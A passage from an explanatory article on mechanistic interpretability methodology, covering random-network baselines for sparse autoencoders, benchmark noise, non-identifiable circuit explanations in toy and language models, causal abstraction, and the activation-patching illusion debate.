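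The third explanation, favoured by most of the SAE researchers who replied to Heap and colleagues in early 2025, is that a high score is too easy to get. Karvonen, who led the development of SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring procedure. Others pointed out that a latent tied to one token is the easiest kind to describe, and expected closer inspection to show that latents from random networks were much worse. Anthropic researchers had closely examined latents from a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. They found many single-token latents and could make little sense of the rest.

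Other results support this explanation. Heap and colleagues deliberately trained poor SAEs with very few latents. These reconstructed the activations badly but had interpretability scores similar to those of normal SAEs. Causal editing can also be an easy test. One of the frozen SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Llama-3-8B scored 0.49 for editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE, even though the frozen one explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at sparse probing. An edit that changes nothing fails to move Paris, but it gets about half marks because it leaves every other fact in place.

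The second and third explanations are compatible, and together they account for most of the evidence. Language contains many simple regularities that survive in a random network, and finding them counts fully towards the usual scores. Korznikov and colleagues moved towards this position in a later version of their paper, where they call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that SAEs fail to learn anything from trained models.

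Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE to calculate how far two single scores must differ before the difference is reliable. For automated interpretability, the threshold was 0.016 with 1,000 latents. Korznikov and colleagues used 200 latents. If most of the noise comes from the choice of latents, their threshold would be √5 times larger, or about 0.036. Their best baseline and the trained SAE differ by only 0.03, so a single run gives little evidence that either is better.

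Some tests had worse problems. One measures how well deleting a few latents removes an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession, from a classifier. On synthetic data, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on this test. Sparse probing did better: its scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with how well the SAEs matched the true features. But when Chanin compared four close variants of one design on real activations, a different variant scored best for each of three training seeds on several tests, including the one-latent version of sparse probing.

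Randomising the model tests whether a latent reflects something the model learned, while randomising the SAE tests whether training the SAE was necessary to find it. A latent can pass one test and fail the other. The "Stark" latent came from a trained SAE on a randomised model, and a frozen encoder can contain a latent that responds by chance to something a trained model learned. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new SAE design and comparing the scores on each measure separately. This would catch an SAE that does no better than the baselines, but not one whose latents reflect the vocabulary of its training text rather than anything the model learned.

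Average scores are also weak evidence about any particular latent. Someone who claims that a model has a latent for deception, for example, should check that the latent responds to many different wordings of the idea but not to the same words used in other senses. They should also check that the same search through an SAE trained on a random network finds no latent that does as well.

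## When several explanations fit equally well

A random control compares a trained network with untrained ones, not two explanations of the same trained network with each other. Suppose a circuit reproduces 95% of a trained network's answers, while the best circuits of that size in 100 untrained networks reproduce 60% at most. The circuit gets the lowest *p* possible with 100 controls, 1/101. Another circuit of the same size, with no parts in common, may also reproduce 95% of the answers. It would get the same *p*, so the test would give no reason to prefer either circuit.

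A published circuit can fit a model no better than a smaller circuit contained within it. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six circuits that earlier researchers had described. One of them, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. It matched the full model better than random circuits did, even those 90% as large as the model. Yet Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its connections without making the match any worse.

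They also set three stricter tests. The first checked whether the circuit and the full model were equally likely to outperform each other, the second whether removing the circuit left the rest of the model's performance unrelated to the full model's, and the third whether every connection in the circuit was needed. Two circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand passed all three. Of the four circuits discovered in trained networks, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two passed none. Even a pass can be weak evidence, because a circuit passes each test when the data show no fault, and a small sample may not show one.

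### Three choices behind every explanation

To say when the evidence favours one explanation, Méloux and colleagues describe an interpretability task in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* by three choices:

- the questions that the explanation must answer, with a weight μ(*q*) for each question *q*
- the explanations allowed, such as linear probes or circuits
- the measure of error, *D*, which compares the explanation's answer with what the network really does.

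The average error of an explanation *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = Σ μ(*q*) × *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*),

where the weights add up to 1. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest average error, ignoring any differences that the researcher has agreed in advance to disregard. That lowest error, the residual risk, can be zero even in a task that is not identifiable, because several explanations may all be perfect.

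### A network with two pathways

Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network. Let *X* be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two internal components, A and B, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals *X*, and either component alone would be enough. This is called overdetermination, which means that several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour.

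The allowed explanations are the circuits {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To run a circuit, the researcher sets every component outside it to 0. A circuit's error is the probability that its output differs from the network's.

On ordinary inputs, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have zero error. Preferring small circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No rule that treats the two components alike can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

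Now add four questions: what does the network output if someone forces A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1? A circuit ignores changes to any component outside it. Forcing A to 1, for example, makes the network output 1 whatever *X* is. The circuit {B} still outputs *X*, so it is wrong half the time. The table gives the errors when all five questions have equal weight. (The figures are not from the paper, which proves only that {A, B} has the lowest error.)

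| Question | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A forced to 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A forced to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B forced to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B forced to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average error | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

The task is now identifiable, and the answer is {A, B}, the circuit that a preference for small circuits would have eliminated. Other positive weights would change the errors of 0.2 and 0.7, but {A, B} would still fit best. As long as some allowed explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it. However, each added question requires more experiments on the network.

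A alone is still enough to produce the behaviour. The error of 0.2 counts against the circuit {A} only as an account of everything that can affect the output. A researcher who reports a circuit therefore needs to say whether they are claiming that it is enough to produce the behaviour or that it includes everything that can affect the output.

Overdetermination can also hide a mechanism. Forcing A to 0 leaves the output unchanged on every input, and so does forcing B to 0. A researcher who disabled one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others that found this kind of compensation in language models. Disabling both components together solves the problem in the tiny network, but in a large one nobody knows in advance which combinations to try, and 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs.

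### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues measured how common such ties are in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

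They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, at least up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

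These counts overstate the disagreement. The paper lists 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. Two of them agree that neuron P is 1 when the inputs are equal and that neuron Q is 1 unless both inputs are 1, but one gives the output as "not P" and the other as "Q and not P". These differ only if P and Q are both 0, which never happens on ordinary inputs, because P is 0 only when the inputs differ, and Q is then 1. A researcher could force both neurons to 0 to see which reading is right. Ties of this kind arise when researchers ask too few questions, as in the two-pathway network.

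Other explanations that fit equally well differ only in labelling. Four of 56 candidate formulas matched the same network, but swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 at some neurons turns two of them into the other two. That leaves two different formulas, each of which fits at several sets of neurons.

The search also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this as an example of finding explanations for random networks. But these networks did compute the gate, so an explanation of how they did it isn't necessarily spurious.

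### Circuits that change with the data

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can check whether a method keeps finding the same one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this for EAP-IG, a popular method that estimates each connection's importance instead of disabling connections one by one. They used three language models and three tasks, and drew 100 bootstrap samples of the data. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

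The average overlap was 0.56, and the circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 44% of inputs. When the team paraphrased the prompts instead of resampling them, the overlap was 0.80 and the answers differed on 15% of inputs. These averages are not directly comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. In one model, the circuits' answers on that task differed from the full model's about three quarters of the time.

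Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the task of choosing a later year. The circuits shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086), yet they fit almost equally well, with errors of 19% and 20%. For another task, identifying which of two people receives something, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or a single shared connection. But those circuits failed to match the model on at least 69% of inputs, so they are better evidence of poor explanations than of several good ones.

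Méloux, Portet and Peyrard say that such instability is consistent with a lack of identifiability but does not prove it. Some of the instability could come from small samples or the method's approximations. When they calculated the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With a faster approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

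They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. But a circuit can be stable even when another fits equally well. For example, a program that always tried A first would return {A} for every sample from the two-pathway network, with a perfect overlap of 1.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Other researchers begin with an algorithm and ask whether the network implements it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a theory of what it means to implement an algorithm, aimed at avoiding "just-so" stories about networks. Its central requirement is that changes to the network's activations have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables.

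The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, takes the part of the activations that supposedly holds a variable in one run, and copies it into the other run. The test succeeds if the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Forcing A to 1 in the two-pathway network is an interchange intervention, because A is 1 when *X* is 1.

The researcher also needs a map that specifies which part of the activations holds which variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an unrestricted map can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. One condition is that every layer preserves all the information about the input. A powerful enough map can then perform computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

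The proof does not cover random networks because it assumes that the network solves the task, so the evidence about them comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia models sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, ending with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange interventions succeeded 100% of the time in random models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. With a linear map, they came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their success rate during training roughly followed the model's success at the task.

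The flexible map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not in its training data. A researcher could therefore detect this spurious result either by testing the map on new names or by fitting the same kind of map to a random network. Using only linear maps also helps, but Sutter and colleagues could not give a principled reason for this restriction. A linear map may miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, while a flexible map may solve the task by itself.

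### The dispute over activation patching

Makelov and colleagues described another way for an intervention to mislead in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Activation patching stores activations from one prompt and inserts them while the model processes another. A more selective version replaces only the part that lies along one direction. If *x* is the activation to be changed, *s* is the stored one and *v* is a direction of length 1, the result is

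*x*′ = *x* + ((*s* − *x*) · *v*) *v*.

A made-up activation with two numbers shows the problem. The first number records which of two cities the prompt is about, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, although changing it would affect later layers. If *x* = (0, 0), *s* = (1, 0) and *v* = (1, 1)/√2, the patched activation is (½, ½). Because the second number has changed, the model's output may change too. The researcher may then conclude that the model normally reads the city from direction *v*, when the patch has actually activated a normally dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

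In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but still credited the original paper with advancing the field.

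Wu and colleagues also argued that such explanations remain useful for predicting and controlling a model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states what its explanation is for. In the made-up example, editing along *v* controls the output even though the model doesn't normally use *v*, so claims about control and normal use need different tests. But stating the purpose of an explanation doesn't settle the factual question of whether the illusions found in real models came from faulty training and evaluation.

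### Realism, simplicity and description

A realist holds that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can detect it. Méloux and colleagues reply that they can accept this, since a realist still needs evidence that singles out the algorithm. The two-pathway network partly supports the realist, because the right interventions do reveal its full structure. The result of Sutter and colleagues is harder for a realist to accommodate, because if maps can take any form, even perfect success in interchange interventions will not identify the true algorithm. The realist therefore also has to justify a limit on the maps.

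Others would choose the simplest explanation that fits. Méloux and colleagues accept simplicity as a reason to restrict which explanations are allowed, but point out that many incompatible circuits can remain even after a researcher keeps only the smallest accurate ones. Simplicity helps more with explanations that are too flexible than with overdetermination. It is a reason to prefer a linear map to one that can solve the task by itself, but it gives no reason to prefer either A or B.

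A third view, from Bordt and colleagues (2025), is that explanations are statistics that describe a complicated function, much as an average describes a set of measurements. Méloux and colleagues agree about claims that concern only ordinary inputs, but argue that a claim such as "this component implements this step" requires interventions. This seems right, because A and B in the two-pathway network are equal on every ordinary input, so no amount of ordinary data can separate their effects. A researcher who reports only that both components match the input is correct and needs no causal test.

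In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) approach the problem through the history of neuroscience. They ask researchers to distinguish four claims: that a network contains some information, that it uses the information, that a component has a particular role, and that several roles fit together in a particular way. They also ask researchers to treat the kind of explanation as a hypothesis. For example, someone who finds an informative neuron should check whether the same computation is also present across many neurons.

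This adds to the framework of Méloux and colleagues, which requires researchers to state which explanations they allow but lets them decide which to allow. Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same when the details change. They cite work in which separately trained SAEs found different latents in similar regions of activation space. When several explanations fit equally well, what they have in common may be the safest finding to report. Hu and colleagues don't offer an error measure or statistical test, so the two approaches complement each other.

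One of their examples closely resembles the two-pathway network. When researchers briefly silenced a planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay in the mouse's task ended. Together, these results showed that either side could maintain the activity and help restore it in the other.

### What a paper should report

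Méloux and colleagues do not expect every paper to use their notation, and their framework does not prevent researchers from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation. They ask researchers to state their choices so that readers can judge them. A paper that claims to explain part of a network should report:

- the question, including the behaviour, the inputs, the interventions and the kinds of explanation allowed
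- the error that remains for the best explanation, such as the 19% for the 28-connection circuit
- the uncertainty, including how much the explanation changes with new samples, random seeds and settings
- the null models used, and what each one rules out
- the rival explanations that the evidence does not exclude. For the two-pathway network on ordinary inputs, the honest result is that {A}, {B} and {A, B} all fit.

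Eftekharizadeh gives an example of the last item. In a fourth language model, one intervention passed the test it had failed in the other three, by changing the explanation more than its control did. Eftekharizadeh also reported two other possible reasons for the pass. The real and control edits differed in size, and changing which answer the expert supposedly chose also changed whether the expert agreed with the model.
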